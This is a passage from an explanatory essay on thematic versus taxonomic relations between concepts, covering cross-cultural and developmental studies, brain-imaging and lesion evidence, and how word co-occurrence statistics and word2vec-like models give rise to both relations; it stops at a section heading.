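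A comparison between countries can also hide differences within them. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, a 2024 study of Chinese farmers, used 14 picture triads in which, for example, a rabbit could be paired with a dog or a carrot. It notes that people in China, Thailand and India choose more thematic pairings in such tests than people in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. It adds that within China, the style of thought these tests measure is more common in rice-farming areas than in wheat-farming areas.

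The choice of triads also makes such comparisons harder. In *The role of action representations in thematic object relations*, people favoured thematic partners over taxonomic ones only if the thematic partner and the target took part in a common action. A test with many pairs like shampoo and hair would therefore probably make any group look more thematic than one with many pairs like camel and desert.

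The Michigan scores also illustrate that preference is different from knowledge. Changing the language of the test moved the average for Mainland students by about five points, but it can't have changed what they knew about monkeys and pandas.

### Why organs and diseases follow different relations

A question about what goes with what often has no right answer, but an inference about a new property can be right or wrong, which gives people a reason to use one relation instead of the other.

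*Inductive Reasoning Differs Between Taxonomic and Thematic Contexts* gives the example of someone who knows that bears have sesamoid bones and wonders whether moose or salmon have them too. Moose are the better guess because they are biologically more similar to bears. Related species inherit much of their anatomy from common ancestors, so a gene or an organ found in one is usually found in the others. But if the bears had a parasite, salmon would be a reasonable guess, because bears eat salmon and a parasite can pass from prey to predator.

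Contact can spread a disease, but many germs can infect only closely related species, so someone who expects a disease of ducks to spread to other birds may well be right. Contact is still a reason to expect two species to share a disease, though it is almost no reason to expect them to share an organ.

Whether people reason this way depends partly on what they know. Betz and Coley's *Development of Conceptual Flexibility in Intuitive Biology* describes a study in which Shafto and Coley compared commercial fishermen with undergraduates who had no marine expertise. The undergraduates relied on taxonomic relations for every kind of generalisation about fish. The fishermen did too when they knew nothing about the property, such as having something called "endo" inside. But when the property was a disease, they used ecological relations, which are thematic relations between living things that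 share a habitat or interact, for instance as predator and prey.

Fishermen and undergraduates differ in many ways besides what they know about fish, so comparing the two groups is not conclusive. Comparing the fishermen's own answers gives stronger evidence, because they used kind for one property and ecology for another, which a fixed preference for either relation can't explain. They also seem to have defaulted to kind when the property gave them no other basis for an answer.

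Children begin to make the same distinction in primary school. In an earlier study of the children whom Betz and Coley later examined, researchers said that a plant such as a cattail had either a disease or something inside it. They then asked whether a dandelion, which is also a plant, or a frog, which also lives in wetlands, was more likely to have it too. Children of different ages and backgrounds were about equally likely to reason from kind when the property was something inside. Older children, rural children, and children who explored nature unsupervised were more likely to make ecological inferences about disease.

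Rural six-year-olds already tended to rely on taxonomic kind when reasoning about insides and on ecological relations when reasoning about disease. Suburban and urban children did so only when they were older. Each child heard about only one of the two properties, so the study shows a difference between groups of children but does not show that any one child could switch between the two relations.

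### Knowing a relation and thinking of it

A city child who ignores ecology when reasoning about a disease may not know which plants and animals live together, or she may know but not think of it. Betz and Coley describe the first as a lack of availability and the second as a lack of salience. Every salient relation is available, since a relation can't come to mind unless a person knows it or can work it out, but many available relations are not salient.

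Ross and Murphy's 1999 research on food shows that thematic and taxonomic relations can affect similarity judgments differently. Students who saw the word "broccoli" readily put it in both taxonomic categories, such as vegetables, and thematic ones, such as dinner foods, so both relations were available to them. Bringing breakfast foods to mind before people compared bagels and orange juice made the two seem more similar, but bringing meat to mind did not change how similar bacon and beef seemed.

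The usual interpretation is that people already had the taxonomic category in mind, so the reminder added nothing. Or bacon and beef may have already seemed so similar that there was little room for an increase. Either way, the result for bagels and orange juice shows that people can know a thematic relation well and still give it more weight after a reminder.

Betz and Coley studied availability and salience in 452 schoolchildren in New England. In the first of two studies, children sorted 15 pictures of local plants and animals into groups. Rural and urban children grouped the pictures similarly, mostly by kind, but the rural children more often explained their groups in ecological terms. A single sort could not show whether the urban children knew the ecological relations, so in the second study 348 children sorted a smaller set of pictures twice.

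| Habitat | Plant | Bird | Invertebrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland | Cattails | Duck | Slug |
| Meadow | Milkweed | Blue jay | Grasshopper |
| Forest | Pine tree | Woodpecker | Termite |

The experimenter asked each child to put together the things that go together, then shuffled the cards and asked for a new grouping. Betz and Coley treated the first sort as a measure of salience and the second as a measure of availability, because by the second sort the children had already used the relation that came to mind most easily.

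On the first sort, 76% of the pairs that children put together were of the same kind and 11% were from the same habitat. On the second sort, the figures were 33% and 31%. These second-sort figures are only modestly above chance. Random grouping would give about 25% on each, because nine of the 36 possible pairs share a kind and nine share a habitat.

The children's explanations are better evidence that they knew about ecology. They explained 59% of their groups by kind and 19% by ecology on the first sort, and 17% by kind and 55% by ecology on the second. Many children evidently knew ecological relations that they had not used at first, even if their ideas about what lives where did not always match the researchers' grid.

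Experience seemed to affect both availability and salience. Children from more rural towns used more ecological pairs and explanations on the second sort. On the first sort, children who spent more time in unstructured outdoor activities, such as exploring nature, gave more ecological explanations. Visits to zoos and aquariums did not have the same effect, and children who visited them more often changed their groupings less between sorts.

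The same children had also made inferences about new properties. For example, they learned that a herring had "andro" and chose whether a clownfish (the taxonomic match) or a penguin (the ecological match) was more likely to have it. Half the children heard that andro was stuff inside the animal, and the other half that it was a disease.

Betz and Coley then tested whether the way children sorted the cards predicted how often they chose the ecological match, after accounting for age and their town's population density. Children who made one standard deviation more ecological pairs on the first sort made 0.14 standard deviations more ecological inferences. For ecological pairs on the second sort, the figure was −0.01. For ecological explanations, the figures were 0.12 on the first sort and 0.06 on the second, and only the first was reliably above zero. In these data, the salience of ecological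 relations predicted ecological inferences, but their availability did not.

This makes sense if availability is necessary but not enough. A child may know that herring and penguins both live in the sea, but that will not affect her answer about andro unless she thinks of it. Even if she does, she may not use it, especially if she has heard that andro is an internal part.

The evidence for salience is better than the evidence against availability. Salience predicted the inferences only weakly, and the result was a correlation, so an interest in nature might have led some children both to sort by habitat and to make ecological inferences. The second sort is an imperfect measure of availability. A child who sorts by habitat first is likely to sort by kind next, which gives her a low ecological score on the second sort even though she knows the relation. Few children did this, but they would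 have weakened any link between the second sort and the inferences. A better test would count a relation as available if a child used it in either sort.

### When there is little time to think

If people tend to use whichever relation is more salient, time pressure should make them do so more. Betz and Coley describe an experiment that fits this prediction. Students at an urban university made inferences about new properties of animals, sometimes under time pressure. Time pressure made them less able to use ecological relations but did not affect their taxonomic inferences. The students knew the ecological relations, since they could use them when they had more time.

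One of Gentner and Brem's experiments, as Simmons and Estes describe it, seems to point the other way, because thematic relations had more influence when people had less time. Gentner and Brem told people to choose the taxonomic match for an item within either one or two seconds. People wrongly chose thematic partners more often than unrelated items, and this difference was greater with the one-second limit.

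The two results are compatible if time pressure favours whichever relation comes to mind first, rather than always favouring one type. A familiar pairing like bee and honey comes to mind quickly, even when someone is trying to ignore it. City students may need longer to remember that two animals share a wetland and to work out what this means for a disease. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, but it fits the earlier finding that mental effort depends mainly on how strongly two things are related.

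People therefore hold both thematic and taxonomic relations, and which they use depends partly on the property being inferred, their knowledge and the time they have. If this is right, time pressure should reduce fishermen's use of ecological relations less than it reduces students', at least when the question is about a fish disease.

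## One semantic system in the brain or two

People can use both thematic and taxonomic relations. The brain might have a separate system for each, or a single store of knowledge that people draw on in different ways. Neuroscientists have two main accounts, which differ over the anterior temporal lobe and the temporoparietal cortex. The anterior temporal lobe is the front end of the temporal lobe, roughly behind the temple. The temporoparietal cortex is above and behind the ear, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

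The dual-hub account proposes that the brain has two hubs, areas that combine information from the senses, movement and language into concepts. On this account, the anterior temporal lobe holds taxonomic knowledge and temporoparietal cortex holds thematic knowledge. Thompson, Davey and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic control deficits impair understanding of thematic relationships more than object identity*, explain why these locations are plausible. The anterior temporal lobe is at the end of a pathway that processes appearance, and things of the same kind often look alike. Temporoparietal regions respond to movement and action, which are important in events.

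In the rival account, controlled semantic cognition, a single hub, the anterior temporal lobe, holds both kinds of knowledge. A network of control regions, mainly in the left frontal lobe and towards the back of the left temporal lobe, selects the knowledge a task needs. A lamp goes with reading but also with a bicycle, and connecting it with a bicycle means setting aside the stronger link with reading. A lamp's appearance changes less from one situation to another. Thematic judgements may therefore need more control than taxonomic ones, and someone with damage to the control regions could seem to have lost thematic knowledge that they still have.

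The two accounts differ most directly on the role of the posterior middle temporal gyrus, a strip towards the back of the temporal lobe. In the dual-hub account it helps store thematic knowledge, while in the other it helps control retrieval.

| Evidence | Dual-hub account predicts | Controlled semantic cognition predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the anterior temporal lobe | More for taxonomic pairs | More for closely related pairs of either type |
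| Activity in the posterior middle temporal gyrus | More for thematic pairs, whether easy or hard | More for weakly related pairs of either type |
| Damage to the anterior temporal lobe | Loss of mainly taxonomic knowledge | Loss of both kinds of knowledge |
| Damage to temporoparietal cortex | Loss of thematic knowledge, including strong links | Trouble with any judgement that needs control, such as one about a weak link |

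### When one relation is harder to judge

In most imaging studies, people judge whether two words or pictures are related while a scanner records their brain activity. If the thematic pairs are harder to judge than the taxonomic ones, a region that responds to mental effort will look like a thematic region.

Whether thematic or taxonomic relations are harder to judge depends on the materials. In an experiment by Chapman and Hartwigsen, described in *The role of the angular gyrus in semantic cognition*, 41 adults judged thematic relations between drawings more slowly and with more errors than taxonomic ones. With other materials, thematic pairs are easier. This may be one reason why studies have found thematic effects in different brain areas.

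Researchers can correct for difficulty in their analysis, for example by accounting for response times. *Dissociations in semantic cognition* (Teige, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2019) describes an fMRI study (fMRI tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity) that controlled for difficulty and found a common response to both relations throughout the regions that process meaning. Researchers can instead choose pairs that are equally difficult.

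Teige and colleagues took the second approach. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and can track changes over thousandths of a second. They analysed data from 19 people, who read 95 target words. Each target followed a taxonomically related word on one trial, a strong thematic partner on another and a weak thematic partner on a third. "Cat" could follow "mole" (taxonomic) or "cushion" (weakly thematic).

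The taxonomic and weak thematic pairs were about equally hard. Raters gave both sets an average of 4.5 out of 7 for how easy the connection was to identify, and people in the experiment were about equally fast and accurate on both. The strong thematic pairs averaged 6.3 for ease. Comparing the taxonomic pairs with the weak thematic pairs therefore isolates the type of relation, while the strong and weak thematic pairs share a relation type, so comparing them isolates difficulty.

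Both accounts were partly right about the posterior middle temporal gyrus. About 250 to 400 milliseconds after the second word appeared, the region responded more to thematic pairs than to taxonomic ones, even when the thematic pairs were easier. Between 400 and 600 milliseconds, it responded more to weak thematic pairs and to taxonomic pairs than to strong thematic pairs, as one would expect if it helps with harder judgements of either type.

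The results for the anterior temporal lobe were less favourable to the dual-hub account. The region responded more to taxonomic pairs than to either sort of thematic pair, but only in the first 75 milliseconds after the second word appeared, which is very early for a response to the word's meaning. The first word differed between conditions and had appeared only 350 milliseconds before the second, so the effect may have come from the first word rather than the relation between the two.

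From about 200 milliseconds, the region responded more to strong thematic pairs than to weak ones, and later more to taxonomic pairs than to weak thematic ones. Teige and colleagues scored the pairs with word2vec, a program that compares the contexts in which words occur. The scores were about equal for taxonomic and strong thematic pairs and lower for weak thematic ones. The region therefore seems to respond to how well two meanings fit together, whichever relation connects them, as a single hub would.

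### A thematic effect without a taxonomic one

Thye, Hoffman and Mirman (2025), in *Neural correlates of social and thematic semantics in autistic and non-autistic adults*, used fMRI to compare taxonomic and thematic relations in 48 adults, half of them autistic. Participants judged whether pairs of words were related. The 33 taxonomic pairs and 33 thematic pairs were matched for length, frequency, familiarity, concreteness and cosine similarity. Brain activity did not differ reliably between the autistic and non-autistic groups, so the results below combine both.

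The thematic pairs produced more activity in the angular gyrus, a part of temporoparietal cortex, on both sides of the brain. The anterior temporal lobe was about equally active for both types of pair. fMRI often gets a poor signal from that area, but Thye and colleagues used a scanning method that reduces the problem. Their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller difference.

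The thematic pairs may have been slightly easier. People responded to them about 0.09 seconds faster, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). This is unlikely to explain the result in the angular gyrus, because Thye and colleagues accounted for response times in their analysis. The taxonomic pairs also produced more activity in the left frontal control region. This is some evidence against the idea that thematic relations generally need more control, although the slightly longer response times for taxonomic pairs leave some doubt.

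Within the angular gyrus, however, a lower part responded more to thematic pairs, while an upper part on the left responded more to taxonomic ones. In one analysis, some of the lower part on the left also responded more to words about social life than to other abstract words. Other studies have linked the angular gyrus to attention and to memories of one's own life. Thye and colleagues therefore see promise in the idea that it helps people build a mental model of a situation. If so, it would respond to a dog and a leash because the pair brings a walk to mind, and the brain could store the fact that leashes go with dogs elsewhere.

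A larger body of fMRI research shows a similar imbalance. Thye and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Zhang, Mirman and Hoffman, *Taxonomic and thematic relations rely on different types of semantic features*. It found that both relations engaged the anterior temporal lobe, but thematic relations especially engaged the inferior parietal lobule, which contains the angular gyrus. Some individual studies found the full dual-hub pattern, with a taxonomic effect in one area and a thematic effect in the other.

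Recordings from inside the brain also support the full pattern. In *Intracranial EEG evidence of functional specialization for taxonomic and thematic relations*, Thye, Geller and colleagues (2021) tested 17 people with epilepsy who had electrodes deep in their brains. The electrodes covered both proposed hubs and two control regions, including the posterior middle temporal gyrus. Participants judged whether words were related. About 600 to 800 milliseconds into a trial, certain slow brain rhythms weakened in the anterior temporal lobe for taxonomic pairs and in the inferior parietal lobule for thematic pairs. This weakening is a sign of mental effort and memory retrieval.

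The two control regions showed no reliable difference between thematic and taxonomic relations, so different demands on control are unlikely to explain the results. But the lack of a difference conflicts with the magnetoencephalography results, in which the posterior middle temporal gyrus responded more to thematic pairs. Intracranial electrodes locate activity more precisely than sensors outside the head, but the sample of 17 is small, and epilepsy may change how the brain processes meaning.

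### Brain potentials and the order of events

Electrodes on the scalp measure small voltage changes called brain potentials, which show when something happens in the brain but little about where. Researchers often look at the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. It is smaller when the word fits easily with what came before.

In *Neural underpinnings of thematic and taxonomic processing in indirect semantic priming* (2026), 19 students in Shenzhen saw a brand name and then decided whether a string of characters was a real word. After "Boeing", the word could be "airliner" (the brand's main product), "helicopter" (taxonomic), "suitcase" (thematic) or "shirt" (unrelated). The students recognised all three types of related word faster than unrelated ones. The N400 was smaller for main and thematic products than for unrelated ones, but it was no smaller for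 taxonomic products. A later voltage over the front of the head followed the same pattern.

The experimenters concluded that people retrieve thematic relations more readily. However, the students recognised "helicopter" faster than "shirt", so the taxonomic relation had some effect, and the N400 can't have captured everything that helped them. The materials also overlapped, since the thematic products averaged 4.1 out of 7 for being the same kind of product as the brand's main one, not far below the 5.0 for taxonomic products.

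The result agrees with an earlier one with ordinary objects. Savic, Savic and Kovic (2017), in *Comparing the temporal dynamics of thematic and taxonomic processing using event-related potentials*, showed Serbian students a word and then a picture, and asked whether the two matched. When they did not, the N400 was smaller if the word and picture were thematically related than if they were taxonomically related. The students were about equally fast in both cases. But Savic and colleagues note that most earlier studies had found no difference in the N400.

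Taxonomic relations seem to matter more than thematic ones when people name pictures. *Taxonomic semantic relation prevails in object naming* tested 48 people and found that taxonomic relations had larger and earlier effects. Zhai, Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from scalp recordings in *The primacy of taxonomic semantic organization over thematic semantic organization* (2024). This makes sense because someone naming a horse has to distinguish it from a donkey but is unlikely to mistake it for a saddle.

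Whether thematic or taxonomic relations affect the brain first therefore depends on the task. This is evidence that people process the two relations differently, but it does little to show whether the brain has one semantic system or two, because a single store could produce both patterns if people searched it differently in each task.

### Naming errors after a stroke

Research on brain damage provided much of the original evidence for two hubs. In *Neuroanatomical dissociation for taxonomic and thematic knowledge in the human brain*, Schwartz and colleagues (2011) asked 86 people with post-stroke aphasia, a loss of language ability, to name pictures, and counted two types of error. Calling an apple a "pear" was a taxonomic error, and calling it a "worm" was a thematic error.

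People with severe aphasia tend to make more errors of both types, so Schwartz and colleagues measured whether each person made more errors of one type than her rate for the other would predict. They then mapped each person's damage onto a standard brain, divided that brain into small cubes, and tested whether damage in each cube was associated with more errors of a given type.

Taxonomic errors were associated with damage to the left anterior temporal lobe, and thematic errors with damage to the left temporoparietal junction. The dual-hub account predicts this pattern if damage to a hub blurs the distinctions it normally makes. A person with a damaged taxonomic hub would find it harder to tell apples from pears, and so would mix up their names more often.

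A difference in the location of damage is weaker evidence than a double dissociation in behaviour, in which one person loses ability A but keeps ability B, and another shows the reverse. With only the first person, A might just be the harder ability, which any damage would affect first. The second person rules out this explanation, because A can't be both harder and easier than B. The naming errors don't show a double dissociation. The damage changed the balance between taxonomic and thematic errors, but all of Schwartz and colleagues' participants still made more taxonomic ones.

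Averages across patients can also mislead because strokes do not follow the borders between brain regions. A stroke will often damage neighbouring regions that have different functions, which makes those functions seem to depend on each other. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* reports an example. As a group, people with severe naming difficulties were worse at one type of categorisation than another, which suggested that categorising depended on naming. But two of them could name fewer than 5 of 60 pictures and still categorised objects as well as the control groups. Individual cases like these are stronger evidence that two abilities are separate than a group average is that they depend on each other.

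Naming errors are also an indirect measure of knowledge. *Support for anterior temporal involvement in semantic error production in aphasia* (Walker, Schwartz and colleagues, 2011) notes that people who call a horse a "dog" have often failed to connect the concept with the right word, but may still know what a horse is. A thematic error can even indicate thematic knowledge, since a person who sees a dog and says "leash" evidently knows that the two go together.

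A later study, *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Riccardi, Blackett and colleagues, 2024), found nearly the opposite result for the anterior temporal lobe. Among 79 people with aphasia, damage to the middle and front of the left temporal lobe was associated with a greater proportion of thematic errors, both when the researchers mapped the damage itself and when they mapped disrupted connections between regions. More activity in the surviving anterior temporal lobe was associated with a greater proportion of taxonomic errors.

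The two studies used different measures. Schwartz and colleagues analysed how often people made each type of error, while Riccardi and colleagues analysed each type's share of all errors. More seriously, the dual-hub account can explain either result. If damage to the taxonomic hub makes apples and pears harder to distinguish, people will call an apple a "pear" more often. If it stops pears from coming to mind at all, they will do so less often, and a larger share of their errors will be thematic. Naming errors can't provide a strong test of the account until its defenders specify which effect they expect.

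### Semantic dementia and the control of retrieval

Semantic dementia is a rare disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean, while their speech stays fluent and their everyday memory is relatively good. It damages the front of the temporal lobes more than the back. If the dual-hub account is right, people with the disease should lose taxonomic knowledge before thematic knowledge.

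*Identification of taxonomic and thematic relationships* (Merck, Noël and colleagues, 2020) compared 10 people with semantic dementia, 10 people with Alzheimer's disease and 20 healthy adults. Participants saw a target picture and chose which of two other pictures was related to it. Each target appeared once with a taxonomic match and once with a thematic match, so participants never had to choose between the two.

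People with semantic dementia did worse than those with Alzheimer's disease at taxonomic matching, but the two groups did not differ at thematic matching. A difference in overall severity probably does not explain this, because their average scores on a standard dementia test were almost the same (23.5 and 23.7 out of 30). Merck and colleagues concluded that semantic dementia leaves thematic knowledge relatively well preserved.

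However, Alzheimer's disease affects many parts of the brain and could itself impair thematic knowledge, in which case two groups with the same thematic score might both have lost some of it. Each group also had only 10 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in thematic matching.

Merck and colleagues also describe their earlier experiment with eight people who had semantic dementia. Reading "bed" helped them recognise "pillow", but reading "ostrich" did not help them recognise "neck". Healthy adults showed the reverse pattern. This reversal is harder to explain by general difficulty, because the patients benefited from a link that did not reliably help healthy adults. But a neck is part of an ostrich, so the experiment tested knowledge of features more directly than knowledge of taxonomic relations.

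Defenders of a single hub point to a different pattern in semantic dementia. Thompson and colleagues note that patients tend to fail on the same concepts in different tasks, including matching objects and matching thematic partners, as one would expect if the disease damages the concept itself. A person who no longer knows what a camel is will have trouble connecting it with either an antelope or a desert.

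Thompson and colleagues' own experiment tested the other half of the dual-hub account in 11 people who had trouble with meaning after a left-hemisphere stroke. The strokes had damaged temporoparietal cortex, usually along with frontal areas, but had spared the lower part of the anterior temporal lobe. Participants matched pictures with words. For a picture of a dog, the word might identify it ("Dalmatian" or "animal") or name something thematically related to it, either strongly ("bone") or weakly ("beach").

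The stroke patients had particular trouble with weak thematic partners, and they were also impaired at identifying objects. If the strokes had destroyed a store of thematic knowledge, the patients should have had trouble with strong and weak partners alike. Healthy people showed the same pattern as the patients while doing a demanding memory task. The task can't have removed their knowledge that dogs go to beaches, so it must have made that knowledge harder to retrieve.

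The patients may have had the same problem, but the experiment does not rule out a thematic hub, because a partly damaged store might also lose its weakest links first. In eight of the 11 patients, the damage extended into the frontal lobe, and frontal damage alone could have caused the problem with control.

Magnetic stimulation provides more specific evidence about control because it can briefly disrupt a chosen region in a healthy person. Teige and colleagues describe research in which disrupting either the left frontal control region or the posterior middle temporal gyrus impaired judgements about weakly related words but not strongly related ones. So the posterior middle temporal gyrus seems necessary for controlled retrieval, even if it also has a special role in thematic relations.

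### What activity and damage can establish

The thematic half of the dual-hub account has better support than the taxonomic half. Temporoparietal regions responded more to thematic pairs in the fMRI, magnetoencephalography and intracranial studies, although the part of the area involved differed between studies. The fMRI and magnetoencephalography studies used pairs matched for difficulty.

The anterior temporal lobe is clearly important for concepts, but the evidence that it specialises in taxonomic relations is mixed. The intracranial recordings and the comparison of dementias support this. But the matched fMRI study found no difference between the two relations there, and the region also responded to strong thematic links in the magnetoencephalography study. A single hub for both relations, with some further thematic specialisation in temporoparietal cortex, would fit most of these results.

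However, the evidence for the thematic half comes mostly from brain activity, and a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. After recognising that a dog and a leash go together, someone might picture a walk. A region that helps her picture things would then respond more to thematic pairs, but she could still make the judgement without it. Better evidence that her thematic knowledge depended on the region would be if damage to it stopped her from matching dogs with leashes but not with wolves. Similarly, a language model may not use information that researchers can decode from it.

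Selective damage is therefore stronger evidence for separate systems than selective activity, especially when it produces a double dissociation. Merck and colleagues' results show at most half of one, because semantic dementia impaired taxonomic matching more than Alzheimer's disease did, but neither disease impaired thematic matching more than the other. The other half would require finding people with temporoparietal damage who can still match a dog with a wolf but not with a leash, even though the link between dog and leash is strong and needs little control.

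## How text statistics produce both relations

Children can learn about dogs by walking and looking at them, but a program that learns only from text has to find both relations in how people use words. It can use first-order co-occurrence, as when "dog" and "leash" appear near each other, and second-order similarity, as when "dog" and "cat" appear near the same words, such as "fed".

### Direct counts and shared contexts

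Suppose "dog" appears beside "leash" 10 times and beside "cat" 3 times in a collection of text. By direct counts, "dog" is closer to "leash" than to "cat". Now suppose we also count how often each of the three words appears near "fed", "vet", "walk" and "clip".

| | fed | vet | walk | clip | Cosine with dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| leash | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0.46 |

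Each row is a vector, so we can compare rows by cosine similarity. For dog and cat, the cosine is (64 + 36 + 9 + 0) / (13.49 × 10.05), or 0.80. For dog and leash, it is 62 / (13.49 × 10), or 0.46. By this measure, dog is closer to cat than to leash, even though "dog" appears beside "leash" more than three times as often as beside "cat".

Things of the same kind can usually take each other's place in a sentence. People feed both dogs and cats and take them to the vet, but they don't feed leashes. A dog and a leash play different parts in a walk, so "dog" and "leash" tend to appear with different words. For example, the owner walks the dog and clips on the leash.

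Direct counts capture thematic relations and shared contexts capture taxonomic ones, but only roughly. Dog and leash share the context "walk", so their cosine is well above zero. Some direct counts also link things of the same kind, because people often mention dogs and cats together. How much of each relation a program picks up depends on what it counts as a context.

### How far the program looks

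Programs that learn from co-occurrence usually look at a window, a fixed number of words on either side of a target word. Much of what researchers know about windows comes from the 2010s, when word2vec was a standard way to make word vectors. *Revisiting the Context Window for Cross-lingual Word Embeddings* (2020) describes one version of word2vec, which gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the target and one for when it is part of another word's context. When "leash" appears near "dog", training raises the dot product (the numerator of the cosine formula) of dog's target vector and leash's context vector. It also lowers the dot product for a sample of words that did not appear there.

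Two words therefore get similar target vectors if they appear near the same context words, even if they never appear near each other. Researchers usually compare target vectors, so they mostly measure second-order similarity.

Even so, a wide window can make this comparison favour thematic relations. Suppose the program now counts words much further away, so that the invented counts become these:

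| | fed | vet | walk | clip | Cosine with dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| cat | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.81 |
| leash | 5 | 4 | 11 | 10 | 0.92 |

All the counts have gone up, but those for "leash" have gone up the most. Articles that mention leashes are mostly about dogs, so they also mention food and vets, even if those words are several sentences away. "Leash" now ranks above "cat" on the same measure as before.

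Early research on word vectors found this pattern in real text. *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* (2017) reports that larger windows were known to give more "topical" or "associative" vectors, and smaller ones more "functional" and "synonymic" vectors. *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings* (2016) found that the largest windows did best on a test of topical relatedness, and smaller ones did steadily worse. On tests of similarity, the best vectors came from grammatical contexts, which record, for instance, that "dog" was the object of "fed". *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) says that grammatical contexts group words that can fill the same role in a sentence, such as colours or verbs of movement.

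"Topical" is broader than "thematic", since an article about wild canids will also bring together dogs and wolves, which are similar kinds of animal. Word2vec gives nearby words more weight than its stated window size suggests. For each target word, it picks a window size at random between one and the stated maximum, so with a maximum of three it uses the word two places away only two-thirds of the time.

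Topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into topics, show a similar difference. Some rely on which words share a document, which is in effect a very wide window, while others cluster vectors from a pretrained language model. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 17 topic models on nine collections and scored the top words of each topic for both relations. Models based on document counts leaned thematic, and those that mainly cluster vectors leaned taxonomic. Several models that use vectors but also rank words by their counts were closer to the thematic end.

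The ranking of the models was fairly stable across the nine collections, so the lean seems to come more from the method than from the text. The scores are approximate. They came from a program that Xiao and colleagues trained on language models' judgements, and its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.67 for taxonomic similarity and only 0.51 for thematic relatedness.

### From counts to vectors

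Raw counts exaggerate the links between common words, which appear near almost everything. Theorists therefore compare how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Let P(i, j) be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let P(i) and P(j) be how common each word is. The normalised co-occurrence of the two words is

M(i, j) = 2 (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i) P(j))

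The score is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they occur together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never occur together. It can't go above 2.

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies a close approximation to word2vec and calculates its final vectors from text statistics alone. In this version each word has only one vector, and training brings the dot product of any two words' vectors as close as it can to their score M.

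If each vector had enough numbers, the dot products would reproduce M. This would favour thematic relations, because M measures direct co-occurrence, and dog would have a higher dot product with leash than with cat. In practice, a vector has far fewer numbers than there are words in the vocabulary, so the vectors can't match every score. Training finds the best compromise, and this brings in second-order similarity.

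For example, suppose "dog" and "cat" each score 0.5 with "fed" and with "vet", while "dog" and "cat" score 0 with each other, as do "fed" and "vet". Each word scores 1 with itself. Vectors of four numbers can reproduce all these scores. But if each word gets only one number, the best fit gives all four words 0.71, so every dot product is 0.5, including the one for "dog" and "cat". Compression has made these two words similar because they share neighbours, although they occur together no more often than chance.

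Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found a similar effect in real text. The vectors for the months of the year form a circle, with each month next to the ones before and after it. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, as long as the vectors were moderately short. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year. For instance, "snow" could link December to January even if no sentence contained both months.

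### A tree in the co-occurrence counts

If direct co-occurrence shapes word vectors, it could also give them a taxonomic structure. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, worked out what that structure should look like. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that places each noun under more general ones, such as "bird" under "animal" and "animal" under "organism". The distance between two words is the number of steps between them in this hierarchy. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal", and "bird" and "tree" are four, through "animal", "organism" and "plant".

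Nava and Wyart assume that words close together in the tree occur together more often:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [C(d) + ε(i, j)]

Here d is the distance between the words, C(d) is the average effect of that distance, and ε(i, j) is the part specific to the pair. They then drop ε and study C(d).

To check the assumption, they counted the words in English Wikipedia that WordNet lists as nouns. They averaged M at each distance from zero to six steps and found that it fell roughly exponentially, following the curve 1.967 × exp(−1.235d). On this curve, two words under the same parent score 0.166, meaning they occur together about 18% more often than chance. Words four steps apart score 0.014, or about 1% more often than chance. These effects are small, but they are averages over thousands of pairs and fall steadily with distance.

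An eigenvector of M is a pattern of values, one for each word, that keeps its shape when multiplied by M. The multiplication only scales the values, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one of the numbers in every word's vector, and compression keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

A simplified case with only four words makes this easier to follow. On the fitted curve, each word scores 1.967 with itself, bird and fish score 0.166, flower and tree also score 0.166, and every animal scores 0.014 with every plant. The eigenvectors are these:

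| Pattern | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | + | + | + | + | 2.16 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 2.11 |
| Bird against fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1.80 |

We can check the second row by multiplying the pattern by bird's scores, which gives 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.105. The other three words each give 2.105 or −2.105, so the multiplication only scales the pattern. For the pattern that contrasts bird with fish, bird gives 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. Flower gives 0.014 − 0.014 = 0, because it has the same score with bird as with fish.

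The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the fine ones because bird and fish are on the same side of it, so their tendency to occur together raises its eigenvalue. The same tendency lowers the eigenvalue of the split between bird and fish.

Nava and Wyart proved that this holds for larger trees that also include more general words, such as "animal". They assume that every word above the bottom level has the same number of branches, and that the average score is positive and falls with distance. The leading eigenvector then has the same sign for every word, and the main eigenvector for a broad split has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the main eigenvector for a finer split below it. These results do not depend on exactly how the score falls with distance.

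Compression makes the taxonomic structure much more visible. In the four-word case, the cosine of bird and fish is only 0.08 when the vectors keep all four numbers. When they keep only the two numbers with the largest eigenvalues, bird and fish have identical vectors, while the cosine of bird and tree is 0.01. A program with limited room would learn the difference between animals and plants before the difference between birds and fish.

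### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

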